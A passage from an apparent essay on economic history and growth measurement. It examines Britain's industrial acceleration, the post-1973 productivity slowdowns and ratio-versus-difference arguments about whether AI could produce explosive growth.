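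The obvious objection is that steam engines and coal furnaces are technology. If inventors made land less important, then it is misleading to list this as a cause of growth other than technical change. Bouscasse and colleagues largely accept this, and describe the choice between calling it productivity growth and calling it structural change as a matter of how detailed a model one uses. The economist Daniel Giedeman goes further and argues that economists have no theoretical reason to look for technical progress only in TFP, because it can also change the shares of income that go to land, labour and capital. (He finds that labour's share fell during the Industrial Revolution, whereas labour's exponent rises in Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates, so the details are far from settled.)

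The objection seems right about the word "technology", but the finding still matters for the argument from precedent. A fairly modest amount of invention raised growth a lot because it relieved the economy's worst shortage. That supports Christiano's view that Kokotajlo overestimated how much new technology a jump requires. It also means the same amount of invention might achieve much less in an economy with no comparable shortage, or if it relieved a shortage other than the worst one. Britain could end its dependence on land only once, since land's exponent in the production function can't fall below zero.

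Steam's part in the escape is less certain. Bouscasse and colleagues infer from rents that land became less important, and point to steam as the main reason, but their model doesn't include fuel. Steam power was still scarce in 1800, decades after land's importance began to fall by their estimates. Coal was already important as a source of heat, supplying half of all energy in England and Wales by 1700. Imported food would also have held rents down, and the model could not distinguish greater use of foreign land from a reduced need for land.

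Tepper and Borowiecki agree that Britain escaped the limits land placed on growth, but they think coal played a small role in this. They calculate how fast the population could have grown without lowering living standards, which is roughly productivity growth divided by land's share of income. Productivity growth of 0.5% a year supports population growth of 1% if land's share is half, but 5% if it is a tenth. The table splits their estimates by cause, in percentage points a year.

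| Cause | 1700–1760 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth, with the economic structure of 1600 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Shift away from production that needs land | 0.3 | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| Interaction of the two causes above | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| More capital per worker | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Coal | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Land improvement | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sustainable population growth | 1.9 | 4.3 | 13.2 |

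No population has ever grown 13% a year, and the figure is so high partly because dividing by a small land share magnifies everything else. It means that by the middle of the century population growth could no longer hold living standards down. Coal's contribution depends on how coal is converted into land. Tepper and Borowiecki estimate how much woodland would have produced firewood of the same value. Matching the coal's energy instead gives a much larger area, and at the top of their range coal alone could have ended the land constraint, though only from the mid-nineteenth century. They accept that cheap fuel also drew industry to the coalfields, a benefit their figure for coal leaves out.

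Coal's importance can also be judged by what it would have cost Britain to do without it. *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869* (Clark and Jacks, 2004) estimates that importing all its coal by sea would have cost England about 3.9% of GDP. If Europe had had no coal at all, England could have imported wood from the Baltic and Canada, at an extra cost of about 2% of GDP for homes and at least another 4% for industry. Growing enough wood in England just to heat homes in the 1860s would have taken 25 million acres, almost as much as the country's 26 million acres of farmland. Spread over a century, a saving of 6% of GDP adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Clark and Jacks call the estimate for industry only "an interesting suggestion", because nobody knows how much so large a demand would have raised the price of wood.

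*Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, by contrast, compares cities near to and far from coal-bearing rock and attributes around 60% of the growth in European city populations from 1750 to 1900 to coal. This is good evidence that coal affected where cities grew, but weaker evidence about its effect on total output, because some of the people who moved to the coalfields would otherwise have worked somewhere else.

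### Capital, farming, schooling and trade

Capital accumulation looks like the largest cause of British growth over the long run. VoxEU's *Capital and economic growth in Britain, 1270–1870* finds that increases in capital per head account for more than three quarters of the growth in GDP per head between the 1340s and the 1860s. The calculation weights capital at 0.4, labour at 0.6 and land at zero, which probably overstates capital's importance somewhat.

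Capital also contributed to the acceleration. In Tepper and Borowiecki's figures, capital per worker grew 0.3% a year from 1800 to 1830 and 1.3% from 1830 to 1860. With a weight of 0.35 on capital, the difference adds about 0.35 percentage points a year to growth. That is nearly half of the 0.76-point rise that Crafts and Mills date to 1822, though the periods don't match. But much of the new capital was railways and machines that nobody could have built in 1760, and Crafts counts such equipment as part of technology's contribution.

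Economists often treat the movement of workers out of farming as a result of growth, since farmers who grow more food per worker free others to make cloth. Tepper and Borowiecki argue that it was also a cause, because an economy with a larger share of its output in industry needs less land for each extra unit of output. In their table, the shift away from land contributes less than productivity before 1830 and more than twice as much afterwards.

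Moving workers out of farming also raises output directly when they produce more in their new jobs (by 0.3% a year in the earlier American example), but that gain stops when no farmers are left to move. Britain had made most of this move by 1950, while France still had many more farmers.

Schooling added a modest 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in Jones's figures for the post-war United States. In England, printing spread after 1450 and literacy rose strongly in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Rising literacy is therefore a plausible reason for productivity growth to have started around 1600, as Bouscasse and colleagues suggest, but a less likely reason for it to have accelerated two centuries later.

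Trade let Britain pay for food and raw materials with factory goods, and by the middle of the nineteenth century its net imports of food and raw materials exceeded 15% of GDP. Tepper and Borowiecki estimate that around 1800 trade lowered land's share of income by three or four percentage points, which raised sustainable population growth from 3.8% to 4.3% a year, a fairly small effect. Their estimate assumes that people would have consumed the same mix of goods without trade, but more expensive food would have changed both what people bought and how much land was worth. The gain from trade was also limited because the price of British cloth fell as Britain sold more of it abroad.

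### Britain and France after 1950

Catch-up growth is the main alternative to new technology as an explanation for Britain's second rise in growth, after 1950. American workers produced 67% more than British workers in 1950, so closing the gap over fifty years would have raised Britain's annual growth rate by about one percentage point.

Britain barely narrowed its gap with the United States in output per person between 1950 and 2000. Christiano's estimate of British growth for that period is only 0.2 percentage points a year above the American rate, and Broadberry's is slightly below it. France grew 2.8% a year, 0.6 points faster than the United States, and gained about a third on American output per person over the half-century, while Britain gained a tenth at most. If catch-up means growing faster than the frontier economy, it accounts for very little of Britain's 2.4% annual growth.

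It looks far more important if one asks why growth rose.

| Country | 1900–1950 (% a year) | 1950–2000 (% a year) | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.75 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Britain | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| France | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Growth rose by 1.6 percentage points in both Britain and France, but by only 0.45 points in the United States. The extra 1.15 points, more than 70% of the British and French rise, came from the fact that both countries had been falling behind the United States before 1950 and then stopped. France went on to narrow the gap considerably, while Britain did little more than keep pace. Keeping pace still involved plenty of copying, because a country can grow as fast as the leader indefinitely by adopting each new technique a few years late.

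Rebuilding after the war explains little of this. In Broadberry's figures, British output per person was already about 18% higher in 1950 than in 1938. If Britain had kept growing at its late nineteenth-century rate of 1.0%, output per person would have been higher still, but the shortfall by 1950 was only about 10%, and making that up over fifty years would add 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. France had no such shortfall, since its growth averaged 1.2% both before and after 1900. Both countries had lost ground relative to the United States, but regaining it counts as catch-up rather than rebuilding.

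Output per person probably understates how much Britain caught up, because people began to work less. In the current official figures, output per hour grew 3.7% a year from 1950 to 1973, while output per person grew about 2.9%. Crafts describes British productivity growth as a roller-coaster with two peaks, in the third quarters of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Catch-up would produce a peak followed by a fall, but American growth also slowed after 1973, so catch-up can't be the only reason for the pattern.

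The next table shows how much of the acceleration since 1800 remains under different ways of removing catch-up. The last two columns start from Christiano's and Broadberry's rates for 1800–1850, respectively.

| Later growth rate | % a year | Rise from 0.4% | Rise from 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1950–2000, nothing removed | 2.4 | 6.0 times, +2.0 | 3.4 times, +1.7 |
| Britain, 1950–2000, limited to the American rate | 2.2 | 5.5 times, +1.8 | 3.1 times, +1.5 |
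| Britain, 1973–2000, after the fastest catch-up | 1.8 | 4.5 times, +1.4 | 2.6 times, +1.1 |
| Britain, 1913–2000, falling behind and catching up averaged together | 1.6 | 4.0 times, +1.2 | 2.3 times, +0.9 |

The second row is the most relevant to Christiano's argument, because the United States sustained 2.2% growth with no other country to copy. Using that rate, about nine tenths of the rise since 1800, in percentage points, remains after allowing for copying. The lower rows give more cautious estimates, but they also mark Britain down for things unrelated to copying, such as two wars and a worldwide slowdown.

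Removing crowding makes a bigger difference than removing catch-up. If population growth reduced Britain's annual growth by 0.6 percentage points in the early nineteenth century, Broadberry's 0.7% would have been 1.3% without it. Crowding reduced growth by only 0.1 points after 1950, so removing it raises the later rate from 2.2% to 2.3%. That leaves technology, capital and schooling to explain a rise of one percentage point, which is less than a doubling. If land's weight is 15%, the early rate is 0.9% and the later rate is about two and a half times as high.

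## Why growth stopped rising while technology kept changing

Growth in Britain and the United States stayed high from 1950 until 1973 and then slowed, apart from one decade of recovery in America. Invention continued throughout, so growth should have kept rising if new technology raises the growth rate. In the 2020 exchange, Kokotajlo wrote that for at least fifty years firms had automated many jobs and made improvements in every sector, yet growth had if anything declined. He wanted a reason to expect the next round of improvements to be different.

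### Two slowdowns and an American revival

Output per hour worked, or labour productivity, shows the pattern more clearly than output per person, because changes in how many people work or how long they work don't affect it directly. The table covers private non-farm businesses in the United States and comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth*. The last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

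| Period | Output per hour (% a year) | From TFP | From more capital per hour | From a more skilled workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1960 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1960–1973 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1973–1981 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1981–1997 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 2005–2018 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Output per hour grew about 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.8% from 1973 to 2018. TFP growth fell from about 1.9% to 0.7%, enough to account for the whole slowdown.

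Computing contributed heavily to the revival of 1997–2005, which returned TFP growth to its 1950s rate. But productivity growth fell every year from 2002 to 2006, and it averaged only 0.8% from 2010 to 2018. Many people had expected more because they thought a new era of technological progress had begun, as Sprague recalls in *The U.S. productivity slowdown* (2021). Sprague attributes 65% of the slowdown after 2005 to slower TFP growth and 34% to slower growth in capital per hour.

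Output per person followed a similar path. It grew 2.5% a year from 1950 to 1973 and 1.8% a year from 1973 to 1995, according to Fernald and Jones's *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014). The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) reports growth of 1.5% a year from 2000 to 2024, compared with 2.4% in the second half of the twentieth century.

Britain had no comparable second boom, and its recent slowdown was worse. Crafts estimates that British TFP grew 2.4% a year from 1950 to 1973, or 1.9% after allowing for a better-educated workforce. *The UK Productivity Slowdown* (Martin, 2025) reports that output per hour grew about 2% a year from 1976 to 2006 but only 0.5% from 2010 to 2019. Most studies Martin reviews find that TFP grew around 1% a year or slightly more before the slowdown and about zero after it. *Is the UK Productivity Slowdown Unprecedented?* (Crafts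 and Mills, 2019) finds that output per hour in 2018 was 19.7% below its pre-2008 trend. The largest earlier shortfall, ten years after 1971, was 10.9%.

Productivity growth slowed before the financial crisis of 2008, so the crisis is unlikely to be the main cause. American productivity growth was already below its long-run average in 2006. Martin finds that British productivity would have stopped growing in mid-2006 without an unusual surge in finance and insurance. *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies* (Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic, 2023) puts most weight on a slowdown in the underlying trend, which began when the boost from information technology ended, though it doesn't rule out some role for the crisis. *The UK Productivity Puzzle in an International Comparative Perspective* (Fernald and Inklaar) traces most of Britain's slowdown to the American one, because a country that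 grows partly by adopting the leader's techniques slows down when the leader does. The main question is therefore why American growth slowed.

### Inventions that could happen only once

Gordon argues in *Is US Economic Growth Over?* that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century brought gains that could happen only once. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958 and has hardly sped up since. Piped water freed women from carrying tons of water into the house every year. Central heating and air conditioning made indoor temperatures comfortable all year round, and most Americans moved from the countryside to towns. Firms spent the decades up to about 1970 developing what these inventions had made possible, such as motorways and air-conditioned offices. Growth slowed once they had finished, and computing raised it only briefly.

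TFP growth tracked the spread of major technologies fairly closely. It was high while electricity and engines were still spreading, dropped after 1973, and recovered for only eight years, when firms adopted computers and the internet.

Every invention happens only once, so that fact alone cannot explain a slowdown. The first railway could not be built again in 1870, yet growth at the frontier continued after the railways. Gordon's account therefore depends on a further claim, that later inventions are less important than earlier ones, and the past gives little help in judging whether that will continue. Fernald and Jones point out that research could become easier after some threshold, come in waves, or run out of things to find, and that past experience is compatible with all of these. The revival is a reason for caution, because a forecaster who applied Gordon's argument in 1995, after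 two decades of slow growth, would have wrongly predicted slow growth for the next ten years, though growth did slow in the ten after that.

### More researchers for the same growth

Growth may also have stopped rising because new ideas take more and more work to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, test this by calculating:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

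Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. In their best-known case, computer chips, the number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity known as Moore's law. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so research productivity has fallen to less than an eighteenth of its old level. For the American economy as a whole, they find that the number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Research productivity fell by more than the number of researchers rose because the economy's productivity growth also fell by almost half.

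A likely reason is that researchers find the easier ideas first. New discoveries can still make research more productive, as computers have, but on these figures that help has not been enough to keep growth rising.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions measuring research progress in doublings, which treats going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 the same as going from 2 billion to 4 billion. If one counts transistors added instead, today's researchers achieve vastly more than their predecessors. The Congressional Research Service mentions a similar view of the whole economy, in which innovations add to productivity instead of multiplying it. Steady invention would then produce a falling growth rate without any decline in what researchers achieve. This is a good objection to calling researchers less productive, but it doesn't help the argument from precedent, which is about growth rates.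 A percentage point of growth now takes far more research, however one measures researchers' output.

Rising research costs are a better explanation for why growth failed to accelerate than for why it fell so sharply after 1973 and again after 2005, because ideas presumably did not become much harder to find in either year.

### Why American growth stayed steady for so long

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had earlier used the same idea to explain why American growth held at around 2% a year while Americans greatly increased their schooling and research. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), he concluded that growth would have been much lower without these increases.

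In his model, people anywhere can use an idea once someone has found it, so American productivity depends on the number of researchers in all the leading economies. He counts those in the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain. If finding ideas gets harder as they accumulate, a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, and steady growth requires ever more researchers. Leaving aside small effects from capital and from workers moving into research, his equation is:

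growth of output per hour = 0.07 × years of schooling added per year + 0.27 × (growth in researchers' share of the workforce + growth of the workforce)

The 0.07 comes from studies of wages, which find that an extra year of schooling raises a worker's output by about 7%. The average American adult had about 8.5 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.5 in 1993. Over the same period, the share of the five countries' workforce doing research more than quadrupled, and the number of researchers rose about eightfold.

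| Source of growth, 1950–1993 | Contribution (percentage points a year) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.63 | 32% |
| Larger share of workers doing research | 0.97 | 49% |
| Larger workforce in the five countries | 0.32 | 16% |
| Capital and movement of workers into research | 0.08 | 3% |
| Total | 2.00 | 100% |

The first two sources supplied four fifths of growth, and neither can keep rising forever. People can't spend their whole lives in school, and the research share can't exceed 100%. Once both level off, only workforce growth remains. It supports growth in output per hour of about 0.3% a year, a rate at which output per hour takes more than 200 years to double. If the population stops growing, even that disappears. The decline would be gradual. Under middling assumptions, TFP growth takes about 26 years to fall by half after the research share stops rising.

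Jones chose the 0.27 to make the equation fit American growth exactly, so the good fit is no evidence for the model. Direct statistical estimates range from about 0.05 to 0.33, though the lower values make the population's contribution even smaller. Older studies that treat research as an investment usually credit it with only about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, partly because many of them leave out government-funded research. The count of researchers is also rough. Jones notes that the official definition probably excluded the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates, and that official figures may exaggerate the increase in research because it has become a more formal activity.

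His prediction of slower growth has come only partly true. Fernald and Jones show that schooling rose much more slowly for Americans born after 1950 and stopped rising for the most recent generations. But in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, a more skilled workforce added 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in 2005–2018, slightly more than in the preceding boom. Growth slowed because TFP and capital contributed less, so the levelling-off of schooling can't be the main cause of the slowdown so far.

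Growth has also continued past such a limit before. Much nineteenth-century American growth came from a rising rate of investment, which could not rise forever either. When it stopped rising, schooling and research replaced it as sources of growth, and growth did not fall. Research still employs less than 1% of the workforce on the narrow official definition, and China and India could supply many more researchers.

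### Spending on things that improve slowly

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how an economy's growth can slow even if productivity growth doesn't slow in any of its sectors. A string quartet takes as many players and about as many minutes to perform as it did in 1800, while a factory worker produces many times more. As factories raise wages, orchestras and schools have to pay more to keep their staff, so concerts and lessons become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep buying them, a growing share of spending goes to sectors where productivity hardly improves.

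Suppose productivity grows 3% a year in the fast sectors and 0.5% in the slow ones. If the slow sectors make up 40% of spending, overall productivity grows 2% a year. If their share rises to 70%, overall productivity growth falls to 1.25%.

In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), Nordhaus tested this on American industries from 1948 to 2001. He found that prices rose faster in the slow sectors and that the shift towards them lowered overall growth. The mechanism is real, but spending patterns change gradually, and the two slowdowns were fairly abrupt.

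Recent growth also slowed within sectors that used to improve quickly, which Baumol's mechanism can't explain. *Why is Productivity slowing down?* (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, 2021) finds that manufacturing accounts for the largest sectoral share of the slowdown in five advanced economies. In the United States, manufacturing TFP mostly grew faster than TFP in the rest of the economy before the 2007–2009 recession, but the Congressional Research Service calculates that it fell by 0.03% a year from 2010 to 2023. Baumol's mechanism is better understood as a long-run drag that made it harder for any one improving industry to raise overall growth.

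### Growth that official figures miss

Perhaps growth never slowed, and statisticians failed to measure some of it. Fortune (2016) reported that people in Silicon Valley explained the slowdown this way. People now get maps, video calls and encyclopaedias for free, and GDP mostly counts what people pay for.

For this to explain the slowdown, the undercount must have grown. American productivity growth fell from 3.3% a year in 1997–2005 to 1.4% in 2005–2018. Undoing that would take an extra 1.9 points of missing growth every year. The available estimates are much smaller:

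- The Bureau of Economic Analysis' correction for free content is too small to reverse the slowdown.
- Firms also invest in things that official accounts omit or only partly count, such as design and staff training. *Accounting for the slowdown in UK* (2022) finds that counting the full range of this investment explains 5% of Britain's slowdown.
- Ordinary revisions have mattered more. Martin shows that official British data from 2013 put the slowdown in output per hour at 2.9 percentage points a year, while the 2024 data put it at 1.7. Part of the change comes from having more years to average, and a large slowdown remains.

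The missing output would also have to be enormous. Fortune cites two studies that found American GDP would have been $3 trillion higher, or more than $9,000 a year per American, if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate of 2.8% a year. Some people might value free online services that highly, but refrigerators and antibiotics were also worth far more to people than they paid, and GDP didn't count that extra value either.

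Fernald and colleagues conclude that the slowdown in TFP remains after accounting for the main measurement problems, while Goldin and colleagues count mismeasurement as one of several causes. Better statistics may even have made the longer record look more favourable to Christiano's view, since Fernald and Jones attribute part of the faster American growth after 1929 to improved price indexes and to counting some intellectual investment as output.

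### What a steady growth rate can hide

Innovation can increase while the growth rate stays constant. At 2.2% a year, an economy adds about three times as much output per person in its fiftieth year as in its first. If Jones and Bloom are right, each percentage point of growth also takes more research effort over time. Eight times as many researchers in 1993 as in 1950 produced roughly the same growth, so someone looking only at the growth rate would have missed most of the increase in research.

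Kokotajlo's observation that growth had hardly changed despite so many new technologies is therefore weak evidence that those technologies were unimportant. Some of them may have been needed to stop growth from falling. If so, the next jump looks harder. In Jones's model, doubling TFP growth in 1993 would have required at least twice as many researchers, or sixteen times the number in 1950, and their number would then have had to grow faster than before to sustain the higher rate.

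From 1800 to 1941, growth in output per person doubled with each rise of about 70% in frontier total factor productivity (TFP). American TFP rose about 115% from 1948 to 2018, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. If the earlier relationship had held, growth would have nearly tripled. Instead, growth in output per hour fell by half, from 2.8% to 1.4%.

One can read this as a sign that doubling the growth rate has come to require a larger rise in TFP. TFP has grown almost sevenfold since 1800, combining the earlier and post-war rises and leaving out most of the 1940s. Growth in output per person rose from 0.4% to either 2.2% (1950–2000) or 1.5% (2000–2024). Each doubling of that growth rate therefore came with a TFP rise of about 120% or 170%, respectively, roughly twice what the record to 1941 suggests.

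The other reading is that the link between technology and the growth rate is too loose to determine how much research a given growth rate requires. American TFP growth fell from 2.0% a year to zero in the 1970s and from 1.7% to 0.4% after 2005, and no comparable collapse in invention explains either fall. Kelly and colleagues find a wave of breakthrough patents that began in 1985 and continued through the second slowdown. Strong evidence suggests that the research required has probably increased, but with swings this large, nobody can calculate the amount with much precision.

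Christiano anticipated part of this by proposing the comparison of 1800 with 1950 as an "existence proof", meaning evidence that a large acceleration with a limited change in technology is possible. Later stagnation doesn't refute that, but it does make the comparison a poor guide to what usually happens, because the comparison ends shortly before growth stopped rising. To estimate the typical effect of new technology, a forecaster has to include the decades when technology changed but growth didn't rise.

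### Could growth rise more easily from a low rate?

Christiano also suggested that low growth today makes acceleration easier. This is partly arithmetic, since a low rate needs fewer extra percentage points to double. In the American revival, for example, growth in output per hour nearly doubled from 1981–1997 to 1997–2005. But the new rate was only slightly higher than in 1960–1973, and it lasted eight years. The revival is good evidence that growth can recover from a slump, but much weaker evidence that it can far exceed its earlier peak.

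How easily growth could rise also depends on why it is low. If the cause is temporary, a rebound should be fairly easy, but if ideas have become harder to find, each additional percentage point of growth will take more effort than it used to. A lower starting rate means that growth has to rise further to reach a fixed target such as Kokotajlo's 9%.

He also suggested that Western countries could probably grow considerably faster without any qualitative technological change. Britain looks like the best candidate. Returning to its pre-2008 path would mean raising output per hour by about 25%, which would add 1.1 percentage points a year to growth if spread over twenty years. But if most of Britain's slowdown came from slower growth at the American frontier, British firms can't close most of that gap by copying American firms, because those firms fell behind their own earlier trend too.

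The United States has no leader to copy, but it could still use its existing techniques better, for example by building more housing where wages are high. Suppose such reforms could raise output per person by 20% over twenty years. Growth would rise from 1.5% to about 2.4% a year, its average in the second half of the twentieth century, then fall back once the reforms had taken full effect. Americans would be much richer because of this one-off gain in the level of output, but there would be no lasting growth jump.

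## Ways to measure a growth jump, and the different forecasts they give

Suppose a new technology causes another lasting growth jump, as large as an earlier one. "As large" could mean that growth rises by the same multiple, by the same number of percentage points, or by the same amount on some other measure, and the choice makes a large difference to the forecast.

### Four measures applied to the same jump

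Let growth in the past have risen from a to b, and let today's rate be g.

- The ratio is b/a. An equal jump today takes growth to g × b/a.
- The difference is b − a, in percentage points. An equal jump takes growth to g + (b − a).
- The difference can also be expressed in units of normal yearly variation. Growth moves up and down from year to year, and the standard deviation measures the typical size of those swings. If it was s in the past and is t now, an equal jump takes growth to g + (b − a) × t/s.
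- The implied level is how many times richer people become after a given number of years. It is mainly a check on the other three.

The table applies each measure to the rise in Britain's growth rate from 0.4% to 2.4% and gives the resulting forecast from a starting rate of 2% today. The third row uses assumed yearly swings of 4 points in the past and 3 points now.

| Measure | Size of the British jump | Forecast growth (% a year) | Income after 50 years (start = 1) |
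|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | – | 2 | 2.7 |
| Ratio | 6 times | 12 | 289 |
| Difference | 2 points | 4 | 7.1 |
| Yearly variation | half a standard deviation | 3.5 | 5.6 |

The right measure depends on how the causes of growth combine. At its peak, steam added 0.38 percentage points a year to British growth, and it might have added about the same if the rest of the economy had been growing at 3% instead of 1%. The difference between growth rates suits a jump that comes from a few clusters of technology like this, each adding its own gain. But if every research team in the world began to work twice as fast, TFP growth would roughly double, at least for a while, whether it started at 0.5% or at 2%. The ratio is therefore better for a jump in which nearly everything improves faster, as Grace and Christiano believed had happened before. The evidence on past jumps partly supports both accounts.

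### Davidson's tenfold argument

The best-known use of the ratio is in Davidson's work on explosive growth, written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Growth in world output has already risen about tenfold, from 0.3% to 3% a year, so there is some precedent for another tenfold rise, to 30%. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) draws the same comparison with the Industrial Revolution when it asks whether AI could speed up growth by an order of magnitude, but its case rests on separate arguments about what an AI workforce could do.

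The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones whose growth model came up earlier) reviewed Davidson's work and objected to this step. He agrees that growth sped up enormously, and cites an argument by Lant Pritchett that needs no early statistics. People can't survive below a certain income, and American income per person is now about 100 times that minimum. At 2% a year, income takes 233 years to grow 100-fold. If growth had always been 2%, Americans around 1790 would have been on the edge of starvation, and nobody could have survived before then.

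Pritchett's argument sets an upper limit on early growth but no lower one, and this is what makes the ratio so unstable. If growth was once 0.3%, it has risen tenfold, and another such rise takes it to 30%. If it was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning makes 300% a precedent. If it was once zero, the ratio is infinite. The difference hardly moves, since it is 2.7 points in the first case and 3 in the last. Jones therefore thinks that history shows growth can rise by about three points, and that nobody has seen anything like a rise of thirty. (These are rates for total output. At the frontier, growth per person has risen by only about two points.)

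Britain's record has the same problem. The next table adds the figures used in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (Clancy, 2026) and Broadberry's averages for longer periods than those given earlier. The last two columns start from 2%.

| Source and periods | Growth per person, before and after (% a year) | Ratio | Forecast by ratio (% a year) | Forecast by difference (% a year) |
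|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafts and Mills, before 1663 and 1822–1913 | 0.03 and 1.03 | 34 | 69 | 3.0 |
| Clancy, 1252–1652 and 1850–1913 | 0.07 and 1.02 | 15 | 29 | 3.0 |
| Christiano, 1800–1850 and 1950–2000 | 0.4 and 2.4 | 6 | 12 | 4.0 |
| Crafts and Mills, 1707–1822 and 1822–1913 | 0.27 and 1.03 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| Broadberry, 1086–1700 and 1700–1870 | 0.13 and 0.48 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 2.4 |

Forecasts range from 7% to 69% a year using the ratio and from 2.4% to 4% using the difference. The ratio forecast in the top row could be far higher, because Crafts and Mills can't rule out early growth of zero. Clark's early rate for English efficiency growth is too close to zero to give a usable ratio.

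Davidson accepted that the ratio depends on the ancient growth rate and said this made him less inclined to rely on the argument, but he had two replies.

One was a rule that the early rate must have lasted through several consecutive doublings of world output. This excludes zero, because an economy that doesn't grow never doubles. But it allows both 0.3%, at which output doubles every 231 years, and 0.03%, at which it doubles every 2,300, since human history is long enough for several doublings at either rate. So the ratio is finite but could still be ten or a hundred. The rule also can't be applied to income per person, because at Clancy's rate of 0.07%, British income would have risen by only 32% in four hundred years, which is less than one doubling.

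### The economist of 1600

Davidson's other reply was a story about two economists in 1600 who discuss whether growth could ever reach 3% a year. The first says growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, so nobody should rule out another tenfold rise. The second answers, as Jones did, that the ratio is sensitive to guesses about ancient growth, and that history shows only that growth can rise by about 0.3 percentage points. The second also says 3% growth sounds crazy because it would pack centuries of progress into a few decades. Growth did later reach 3%, so the second economist would have been wrong.

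This is a good reply to anyone who treats the largest past difference as a limit, because every record growth jump was outside historical experience before it happened. Davidson claims no more than this, and says the tenfold argument is far from proving that 30% growth is possible.

It is weaker support for the ratio, because Davidson chose a date before a large acceleration. A fairer test would also apply the two rules to later dates. Halperin describes growth per person as rising from 0.01% to 0.1% around 1750, to 1% around 1870, and then to the modern 2%. Suppose that after each step a forecaster expected the next one to be the same size.

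| Forecaster has just seen growth rise | Next rate, by ratio | Next rate, by difference | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.01% to 0.1% | 1% | 0.19% | 1% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 2% |
| From 1% to 2% | 4% | 3% | not yet known |

Each rule succeeded once and failed badly once. The ratio worked when growth was close to zero, and the difference worked once growth was substantial, as it is today. Two trials with rounded figures prove very little, and Halperin leaves open whether to expect growth to stay at 2% or to continue its longer acceleration. But the record supports the ratio less than the story about 1600 suggests. Even using the ratio, the latest step only doubled the growth rate, so an equal one would raise it to 4%.

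The economist who made the correct forecast in 1600 would also have had to wait more than three centuries for it to come true, but Davidson asks whether growth will reach 30% by 2100.

### What 30% growth does to incomes

Jones's other objection was based on the income level that 30% growth implies. After 25 years of such growth, he wrote, people would be 1,000 times richer. The figure is closer to 706 times (1.3^25), and reaching 1,000 takes about 26 years, but the difference doesn't matter to his point. Jones applied the 30% to income per person, whereas Davidson's threshold is for total output. If population grew 0.8% a year, 30% growth in total output would raise income per person a little under 600-fold over the same 25 years.

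Americans' income today is about 100 times the survival minimum, so Jones concluded that a thousandfold gain would require all the progress in human history ten times over in 25 years. He got the ten by dividing 1,000 by 100, but it isn't clear what that number measures. If progress is counted in doublings, a hundredfold rise contains 6.6 and a thousandfold rise contains 10, so the future gain would be one and a half times all past progress. If it is counted in added income, the future gain would be about a thousand times the past one, because history took Americans from 1 to 100 times the survival minimum and a thousandfold gain would take them to 100,000 times. The disagreement about ratios and differences therefore applies to the level of income too, and 30% growth seems startling by the first measure and absurd by the second.

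Davidson thought the comparison with all of history was unfair for another reason. Between 10,000 BC and 1500 AD, better techniques mostly allowed more people to live on the same land, so income per person misses much of the progress. He preferred to say that ten years of 30% growth would bring as much progress as the last hundred years did at 3%. The exact figure at 3% is 89 years, but frontier income per person has grown at about 2%, and at that rate the figure is over 130 years.

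He also suggested an easier way to achieve large gains. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, and some people already spent more than $1 million, so raising everyone to their level would be a hundredfold increase without requiring anyone to invent a new way of living. At 30% growth a year, this would take about 18 years. Jones replied that this was catch-up growth, a different subject. He said poor countries are poor largely because of obstacles such as corruption and insecure property, and he had seen no argument that AI would remove them. Davidson answered that skills are part of the gap, and that AI could supply those. Frontier economies would gain much less this way, because their average income is already several times the world's.

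By the end the two had come closer than their opening positions suggest. Jones worked out that a century of 30% growth would make people 250 billion times richer, which he regarded as practically the same as infinite growth, but he found a limited period, such as a decade, more plausible. Davidson agreed that 30% becomes less plausible the longer it lasts. A decade of it would still raise output nearly 14-fold. (They also disagreed about whether tasks that AI can't do would hold everything else back.)

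A forecaster who doesn't want to choose between the ratio and the difference can start from income levels instead. Halperin estimates that people today have about ten times the income of their great-great-great-grandparents. If AI brought a second tenfold gain, growth would average 2.3% a year over a century, 4.7% over fifty years or 9.6% over twenty-five. The forecaster then has to say how quickly the gain would arrive, which depends on technology and investment. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, likewise advise people to decide first how much richer they expect to be and then work out the growth rate.

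### Clancy's test with yearly variation

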